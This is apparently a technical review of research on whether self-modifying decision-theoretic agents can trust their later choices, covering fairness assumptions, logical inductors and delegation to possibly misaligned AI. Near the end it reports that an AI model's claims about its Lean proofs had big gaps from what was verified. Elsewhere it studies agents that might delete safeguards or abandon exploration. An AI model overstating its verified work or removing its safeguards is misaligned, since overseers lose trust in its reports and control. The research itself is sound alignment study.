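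For example, suppose the agent is certain that it will take an edit that forces a good later action, for a total value of 0.9. The only ordinary action at o is the edit's twin. The agent believes that if it took the twin and then followed UDT 1.0, it would also get 0.9. But it believes that taking the twin would be a sign that it had malfunctioned and would choose badly later, so it values the twin at 0.2. It therefore prefers the edit and takes it, as it predicted. The belief about malfunctioning doesn't conflict with Knowledge of Decision Procedure, because the agent gives taking the twin a probability of zero. All five assumptions can hold here, but step 6 would require 0.9 to equal 0.2.

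The simplest repair is to require the agent to assign positive probability to every relevant combination of actions. A deterministic agent can do this only if it hasn't worked out what it will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note on the theorem, also points out the problem of conditions with probability zero and avoids them in one step by using a different argument.

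### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Demski and colleagues identify Faith in Joint Argmax as a weakness of their proof. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimate of its later choice has to be as good as if it knew the choice.

Suppose an agent can wait, force its later action to be L, or force it to be R. Forcing L is worth 0.6 and forcing R is worth 0.5, so its later calculation will in fact return L. But the agent hasn't done that calculation yet, and it gives only a 0.7 probability to the result being L. (An agent can act on its estimates without having accurate beliefs about what those estimates are.) If the result carries no further information about how good L and R are, waiting is worth

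0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

The agent therefore prefers to force L. Faith in Joint Argmax requires waiting to be worth at least 0.6, but waiting is worth 0.57, so the condition fails and the edit is better by 0.03.

The answer can change if being chosen is itself evidence that an action is good. Perhaps the later calculation will take account of something the agent hasn't yet worked out. The averages for L and R in this table are still 0.6 and 0.5:

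| What the agent does later | Value if the calculation returns L (probability 0.7) | Value if it returns R (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, because of an edit | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| R, because of an edit | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Whatever the calculation returns | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.654 |

Waiting is now better than forcing L by 0.054, so the agent trusts its later self for the same kind of reason that someone leaves a decision to a better-informed expert.

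However, the theorem doesn't cover this case. If the agent's own calculation returns L, L is worth 0.66. Fine-Grained Fairness requires forcing L to be worth the same amount. But forcing L gives no evidence that the calculation would have returned it, so forcing it is worth only 0.60. If forcing L were worth 0.66, the agent would prefer it to waiting.

Faith in Joint Argmax also fails here, because 0.654 is slightly less than 0.66. It fails in almost every case where the agent is uncertain what it will do. By the fourth and fifth assumptions, the agent is certain that its later action will be J, so supposing this changes nothing, and V(x, J) equals V(x). By the rules of probability, V(x) is an average of the values V(x, y), weighted by how likely each y is given x. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so V(x) can equal the value of the best pair, as the third assumption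 requires, only if all the numbers being averaged equal that value.

So if the agent's beliefs follow the ordinary rules of probability, given its best first action, it must either know which action it will take later or consider all the possible later actions equally good. If it also gives every later action a positive probability, which would solve the problem with conditional expectations, it must consider all of them equally good. This conflicts more seriously with the Vingean principle than the chess comparison suggests.

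With the two buttons, an agent can make the right choices without trusting itself to make them. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its other press is red, it values pressing green at $4 and red at $3, so it presses green both times and gets $10. But before the other press it values its own choice at only $4, so it would pay up to $6 for an edit that forced the other press to be green.

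An agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs might not follow the ordinary rules exactly, which could leave room for a better theorem. Demski and colleagues say a realistic theorem needs a believable account of such agents. Their proof also puts one expectation inside another, so it needs probabilities that can refer to themselves. The self-referential probabilities that Christiano and colleagues described in 2013 could make this rigorous, but no computer could calculate them, so the result would still be somewhat unrealistic.

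### Is fairness a reasonable demand?

Demski and colleagues think any self-trust theorem needs some assumption of fairness, since otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying as they are. Everitt and colleagues' theorem needed a similar assumption, that self-modifications don't affect what the agent observes. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, they considered this reasonable if the agent's internals are well enough protected.

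The 2025 proofs need only the half of the fairness assumptions that says an edit is worth *no more* than acting the same way without it. In the table above, forcing L is worth 0.60, less than 0.66, so this weaker condition holds even though exact fairness fails.

The theorems therefore still hold in a world where edits are punished. Designers could build the punishment into the agent's utility function. Everitt and colleagues considered this an easy way to prevent dangerous edits, but their theorem made it unnecessary, and they thought it might be hard to exempt useful edits, such as ones that save computing time.

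Some of the problems that motivated UDT still count as fair. If the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem depends only on what the agent will actually do, an agent that edits itself to take one box does as well as one that would have taken one box anyway. The same is true of an agent that edits itself to pay in the counterfactual mugging, if Omega predicts what the agent will do after any edits.

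The blackmailer with a stolen copy of the agent's original code is a more complicated case. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to formalise the argument that the copy would also consider editing itself to refuse blackmail, and would reach the same conclusion as the agent. If the blackmailer runs the copy far enough to see this, the blackmailer's prediction depends on the agent's effective policy, and the case is fair. But a blackmailer might look only at how the unedited code responds to a threat. An agent that edits itself to refuse would then face blackmail, while one that had always refused would not. This treatment is unfair, but only to the agent that edits itself, so it doesn't give a UDT agent a reason to edit.

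The environment that simulates an agent and rewards it for doing the opposite has the reverse effect. If it keeps simulating the original code after an edit, an agent whose original code chooses action 0 gets a reward of 1 by editing itself to choose action 1. An agent whose original code chooses action 1 takes the same action but gets 0. The edit does increase the first agent's reward, but the fairness assumptions exclude this case.

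They also exclude some ordinary reasons for an agent to rewrite itself. Consider a program that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but whose code is so tangled that a FairBot with limited time can't prove the program will cooperate. The FairBot defects, so the program gets 0. If the program could first rewrite itself as simpler code that behaved exactly the same way, it would get 2.

Such a rewrite doesn't show that the program makes poor choices, so fairness is a reasonable assumption for testing whether a decision rule undermines itself. But an agent that trusts its later choices may still delete a safeguard if a customer pays it to, or if the shorter code is easier for other programs to verify.

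## Self-trust without knowing every consequence of one's beliefs (2025–2026)

The third self-trust theorem of 2025 applies only to an agent that knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues wanted a version for agents that are still working out what follows from their beliefs, and started from logical inductors. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

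### Too early and too late

In a variant of the counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, and an even digit counts as heads. Before calculating the digit, a sensible agent gives heads a probability of one half and would like to commit to paying. If an updateless agent later works out that the digit is even, it should still pay, just as it would after seeing a coin land heads.

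A new logical inductor may not be sensible. On its first day it might price "the digit is even" at 99 cents. By that price, the policy of paying is worth

0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 100 = −8.90

dollars, so an agent that stuck to its first-day beliefs would refuse. More computation would correct the price, but the agent would ignore the correction.

Waiting for better beliefs also has a drawback. The forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares the problem to poker. A player who always makes the best bet for the cards she holds reveals them, so she may do better with a rule chosen before looking. The post describes an agent that knows it will take 10 instead of 5 whatever an unfinished calculation shows, yet may want to commit itself now to taking the 5, which would mean it doesn't trust its later self.

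*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests letting an early stage of the inductor choose the policy, when the agent still knows too little to stop believing that its policy is correlated with others' predictions about it. The stage must be late enough for the prices to be reasonable but early enough that the agent doesn't yet know what it should ignore. Such a stage may not exist for every problem.

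In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski counts this as a real drawback of updateless decision theory (UDT). Causal and evidential decision theory require only the agent's present beliefs (and, for the causal theory, information about causes). UDT also requires a prior, and it is unclear which mathematical truths the prior should include. He mentions that the agent could keep its prior alongside its present beliefs.

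### A coin of unknown bias

Demski and colleagues use an ordinary coin to illustrate how an updateless agent could benefit from later information. Omega chooses the coin's probability of heads uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It shows the agent some sample flips, then makes the flip that determines the payoff. On heads it asks for $10, and on tails it may pay $100, depending on what the agent would have done on heads. Since the agent's willingness to pay can depend on the sample, the rules must also specify which samples Omega considers.

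In Version A, Omega considers only the sample the agent actually saw. If the chance of heads given that sample is p, paying is worth

−10p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 110p

dollars, so the agent should pay if p is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. After a run of n heads and no tails, p is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent should therefore pay after eight heads in a row, when p is 9/10. After nine it is indifferent, and after ten, when p is 11/12, it should refuse.

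In Version B, Omega adds up the probabilities of all the samples after which the agent would pay. If the final flip is tails, Omega pays the $100 with that total probability. The table shows the agent's expected payoff, before it sees any flips, from being willing to pay after ten heads in a row.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $10 × 1/12 = $0.83 | $10 × 1/12 = $0.83 |
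| Expected gain | $100 × 1/132 = $0.76 | $100 × ½ × 1/11 = $4.55 |
| Better response | Refuse | Pay |

The agent pays when ten heads are followed by another, a sequence with a probability of 1/12. In Version A, it gains only when ten heads are followed by tails, which has a probability of 1/132. In Version B, it gains whenever the final flip is tails, whatever the sample, because its willingness to pay after ten heads raises the chance of a reward by 1/11. Being willing to pay after any sample with probability s costs at most 10s dollars on average and gains 50s, so the agent should always pay.

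The agent therefore uses the sample exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to.

They also describe when this happens. Let φ be "I take action a after observation o₁". The value of φ under the prior is a sum over the possible observations:

E(u | φ) = p(o₁ | φ) E(u | φ, o₁) + p(o₂ | φ) E(u | φ, o₂) + …

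If the choice of a hardly changes the probabilities of the observations, or how well things go after the other observations, then only E(u | φ, o₁) depends on a. The best action according to the prior is then also the best once the agent has seen o₁. So a prior that gives the wrong probabilities for the observations does no harm here, as long as its expectations given each observation are sensible. The condition fails in Version B, because paying after ten heads changes what Omega pays after other samples.

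### What counts as an observation

The coin gives a clear list of possible observations, but an agent that only thinks for longer may observe nothing new even though its beliefs change. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible list of beliefs.

UDT then needs a probability for each list. On any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. So the inductor doesn't assign the probabilities UDT needs.

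*Bayesian logical induction*, an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, fills in the missing prices. Eisenstat calls the sentences that the market already prices "small" and the rest "large". Changing the prices of large sentences doesn't let any efficient trader exploit the market, so he can set them as he likes. He rounds the possible price lists so that there are only finitely many, and then imposes two main conditions:

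- Given that tomorrow's list is Q, today's probability for a sentence is the price that Q gives it.
- Today's price for a sentence is the average of its prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by today's probabilities for those lists.

The first condition is a form of van Fraassen's Reflection, which here holds by construction. Suppose a sentence costs 60 cents today, and its price on tomorrow's list will be either 50 or 80 cents. By the second condition, the 80-cent list must have a probability of one third. If that list appears, the price rises from 60 to 80 cents by ordinary conditionalization on "this is tomorrow's list", so a change of mind that came only from further calculation is treated as a response to an observation.

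The two conditions allow many different beliefs. For example, an inductor can satisfy both by being certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability zero to any change that actually occurred in its prices. Its small beliefs would probably contradict that certainty, since logical inductors learn that their prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the construction is incomplete. They also propose a version without rounding, which uses the probability that tomorrow's prices will be close to a given list.

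A UDT agent must also estimate what would happen if it responded to a particular list of beliefs with a particular action. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of two further conditions would help:

- *Real-value coherence* requires expected values to fit together, so that the expected cost of two crates is the sum of their separate expected costs.
- *Universal instantiation*, which Martín Soto proposed, requires belief in a general claim to carry over to its instances, however long they are. If the shop's program is 90 per cent confident that an order limit is safe whatever it comes to believe, it should be at least that confident about each particular list of beliefs.

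Demski and Soto worked out additional conditions in 2023, but the version of UDT they obtained was not very good and did not lead to a self-trust theorem. The new conditions are conjectures too, and Demski and colleagues expect any theorem based on them to remain "woefully unrealistic".

### Allowing for errors in the 2025 proof

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* instead keeps the 2025 proof and works out how much harm the agent's errors do. The manuscript was posted online without an author's name or date, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be later than that. Nothing indicates that it has been peer reviewed.

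The 2025 proof assumed that an agent expects at least as much from "my later action will be part of the best pair" as from the best specific pair. The anonymous author lets the first expectation fall short of the second by up to ε. The rest of the proof doesn't widen this gap, so an edit can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action.

In the earlier example of an agent that could force its later action to be L, the shortfall was 0.03, and the edit was better by exactly that amount. Doubts about the theorem's fourth and fifth assumptions also add to the bound, by amounts that depend on how likely the agent thinks they are to fail.

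The first result looks right and fixes a serious weakness, since the exact assumption left the agent almost no room for uncertainty about its later choice. But the result doesn't guarantee that ε is small. If a safeguard lowers the agent's utility by 0.02 and ε is 0.03, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent preferring to delete the safeguard.

To argue that the errors shrink, the author uses *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an account of rational choice for agents that can't perform every relevant computation. Such an agent faces a long series of choices and tests hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a promised reward. It can dismiss a hypothesis with a high promised reward only if that hypothesis has done badly in tests, and it can't keep overestimating its own rewards on average.

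The manuscript has one hypothesis for each pair of actions, with a promised reward slightly below the pair's true average. The best pair, whose average reward is v, delivers what was promised, so the agent can't dismiss that hypothesis and must raise its own estimate to about v. The agent doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run, so its average reward must reach v as well. No pair is worth more than v, so the agent's average loss shrinks to zero.

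An agent's average loss can shrink to zero even if it never stops making large errors. Suppose it loses 1 on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By round 10,000 it has made 100 errors, and its average loss is only 0.01. That may be acceptable when the agent is buying crates, but it is much less reassuring when the agent is making permanent changes to its own code, because a single error could do lasting harm.

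The argument is also about the rewards the agent actually gets, while ε concerns what the agent expects, and an agent could choose well while expecting to choose badly. The author connects the two by also assuming that the agent's estimates and probabilities match the truth in the long run on everything that matters to the decision. In this part of the manuscript, the agent also picks both actions from a single table of estimates, much as UDT 1.1 would, so neither decision has to rely on the other in the way the Vingean principle describes.

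### Does the manuscript assume its conclusion?

Several of the manuscript's theorems assume what the author calls "Action-Coordination Honesty", which means that the action with the highest true value is not self-modifying. If x is the best ordinary action, m is any edit and w gives their true values, the assumption implies

w(m) ≤ w(x)

The conclusion is that the agent's estimate for m will not, on average, stay above its estimate for the best ordinary action. If the estimates approach the true values, this follows immediately, without any steps from the 2025 proof. So the assumption already contains the conclusion, except for the claim that the agent learns the true values, which is assumed separately. Demski and colleagues instead derived the inequality from fairness and the agent's beliefs about its own decisions.

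The manuscript's last main theorem avoids this circularity. Its agent tries every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. Under the fairness assumption, an edit is worth as much as its harmless twin combined with the action the edit would force, and the agent can try that pair without editing anything. Since no pair is worth more than v and the agent's average reward approaches v, the average advantage of editing approaches zero.

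This argument holds only if the same choice recurs forever with the same average rewards. The agent also has to try bad actions, so the shop's program would sometimes have to order ten thousand crates. The agent can learn about the edit from its experience with the twin only if it already believes that the two are worth the same.

The agent's promise to keep exploring raises a further difficulty. On a round when the agent is due to try a poor later action, it may well prefer an edit that forces a better one. The theorem permits this because such rounds become too rare to affect the average. But if the agent could abolish its exploration altogether, it might do so on one of those rounds, as Everitt and colleagues warned, and the proof would no longer apply. The theorem assumes that the agent will keep its promise, but a theory of self-trust ought to explain why it would.

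The author leaves open what happens if a successor has its own logical inductor, and thus a second set of prices, but suggests that the two agents might communicate. In notes posted as abramdemski (2025), Demski traces the idea of communication between runs of a UDT agent to Scott Garrabrant, who raised it after a conference talk. Demski's first proof sketch was incorrect, and he started again several times.

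### Four directions of trust

Demski and colleagues want theorems to cover trust in four directions: AI to AI, agent to agent (as a test of rationality), human to AI, and AI to human. The theorems about UDT mainly concern the first two. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he could imagine researchers completely solving self-trust under logical uncertainty without learning much about when people can trust AI. A MATS page describes an agent's trust in itself as a simpler starting case, though already a difficult one. On another, Demski explains that he has made perfecting decision theory a lower priority because he wants to model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies.

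Demski's current model represents human inquiry and progress in AI as two logical inductors, both of which update on what they learn. The question is when the first should trust the second. People can check an AI system's record on questions they eventually settle for themselves, but many moral questions are not settled this way. Demski gives such questions as another motivation for the project, since people have to give AI systems feedback on moral matters they are unsure about themselves.

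### When values differ as well as beliefs

Demski's criterion for trust comes from Dorst and colleagues' theorem that you should be willing to let an expert make any decision for you exactly when you totally trust the expert. The theorem assumes that the expert wants what you want. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption.

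Herrmann and colleagues consider a person who is unsure of an AI system's beliefs and values, and assume that the system is certain of both. They prove that, given a rich enough set of possible acts, she should be willing to delegate every decision to the system if and only if it shares every strict preference between acts that she would have after learning exactly what it believes and values. They describe this condition as near-perfect alignment.

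Delegating a narrower range of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. An AI system with the same values will be 60 per cent confident of rain if it is going to rain, and 40 per cent confident if it isn't. She will be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know.

At 50 cents, she gains nothing on average by buying the ticket herself. The system would buy it only when it was going to rain, for an average gain of 25 cents. At 90 cents, neither would buy it. She never does worse by delegating, whatever the price. But if she learned that the system was 60 per cent confident of rain, she would be certain of rain and would want the ticket at 90 cents, while the system would still refuse. So delegation can be sensible for every bet of this kind even though the condition for delegating everything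 fails.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider a system's *reach*, meaning the options and problems it encounters. Suppose a shop owner can compare two suppliers and saves £20 on an average order. A program can compare fifty and saves £35, but it favours one supplier for reasons she doesn't share, which costs her £5. She gains £10 by delegating, although their values differ. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, for example if the program enters high-stakes automated negotiations that she would never have entered.

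### Unvetted results about two inductors

Demski and Anson Berns have been applying these ideas to logical inductors. In *What Comes With Cheap Math* (2026), Demski reports that he has focused on positive results and Berns on negative ones. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, produced most of the mathematics and wrote formal versions of the proofs for Lean, a program that checks them mechanically.

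At the time, Demski hadn't read the Lean proofs or even the exact statements of the theorems. He worked through the arguments in ordinary mathematical language and questioned the model about how they matched the formal versions. His questions had several times exposed big gaps between the model's claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected more. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether those assumptions describe people and AI systems well.

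Demski released the chats and summaries so that others could work on them, but he wanted to check the results and write them up himself before publishing them. No such write-up appears to have come out by early October 2026, so the two-inductor question still has no published answer that the researchers working on it have fully vetted.

He also lists limits that would remain even if all the proofs were right. An agent in the model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model leaves out updatelessness. The model also doesn't account for self-fulfilling prophecies, as when an AI system predicts that a supplier will go bankrupt and the supplier's customers leave because of the prediction. The prediction would then be accurate, but people might have been better off without it. Finally, the model covers only *outer alignment*, the question of what goal people should train a system to pursue.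 A system might meet the criterion for trust on paper, but training could produce one that pursues something else.
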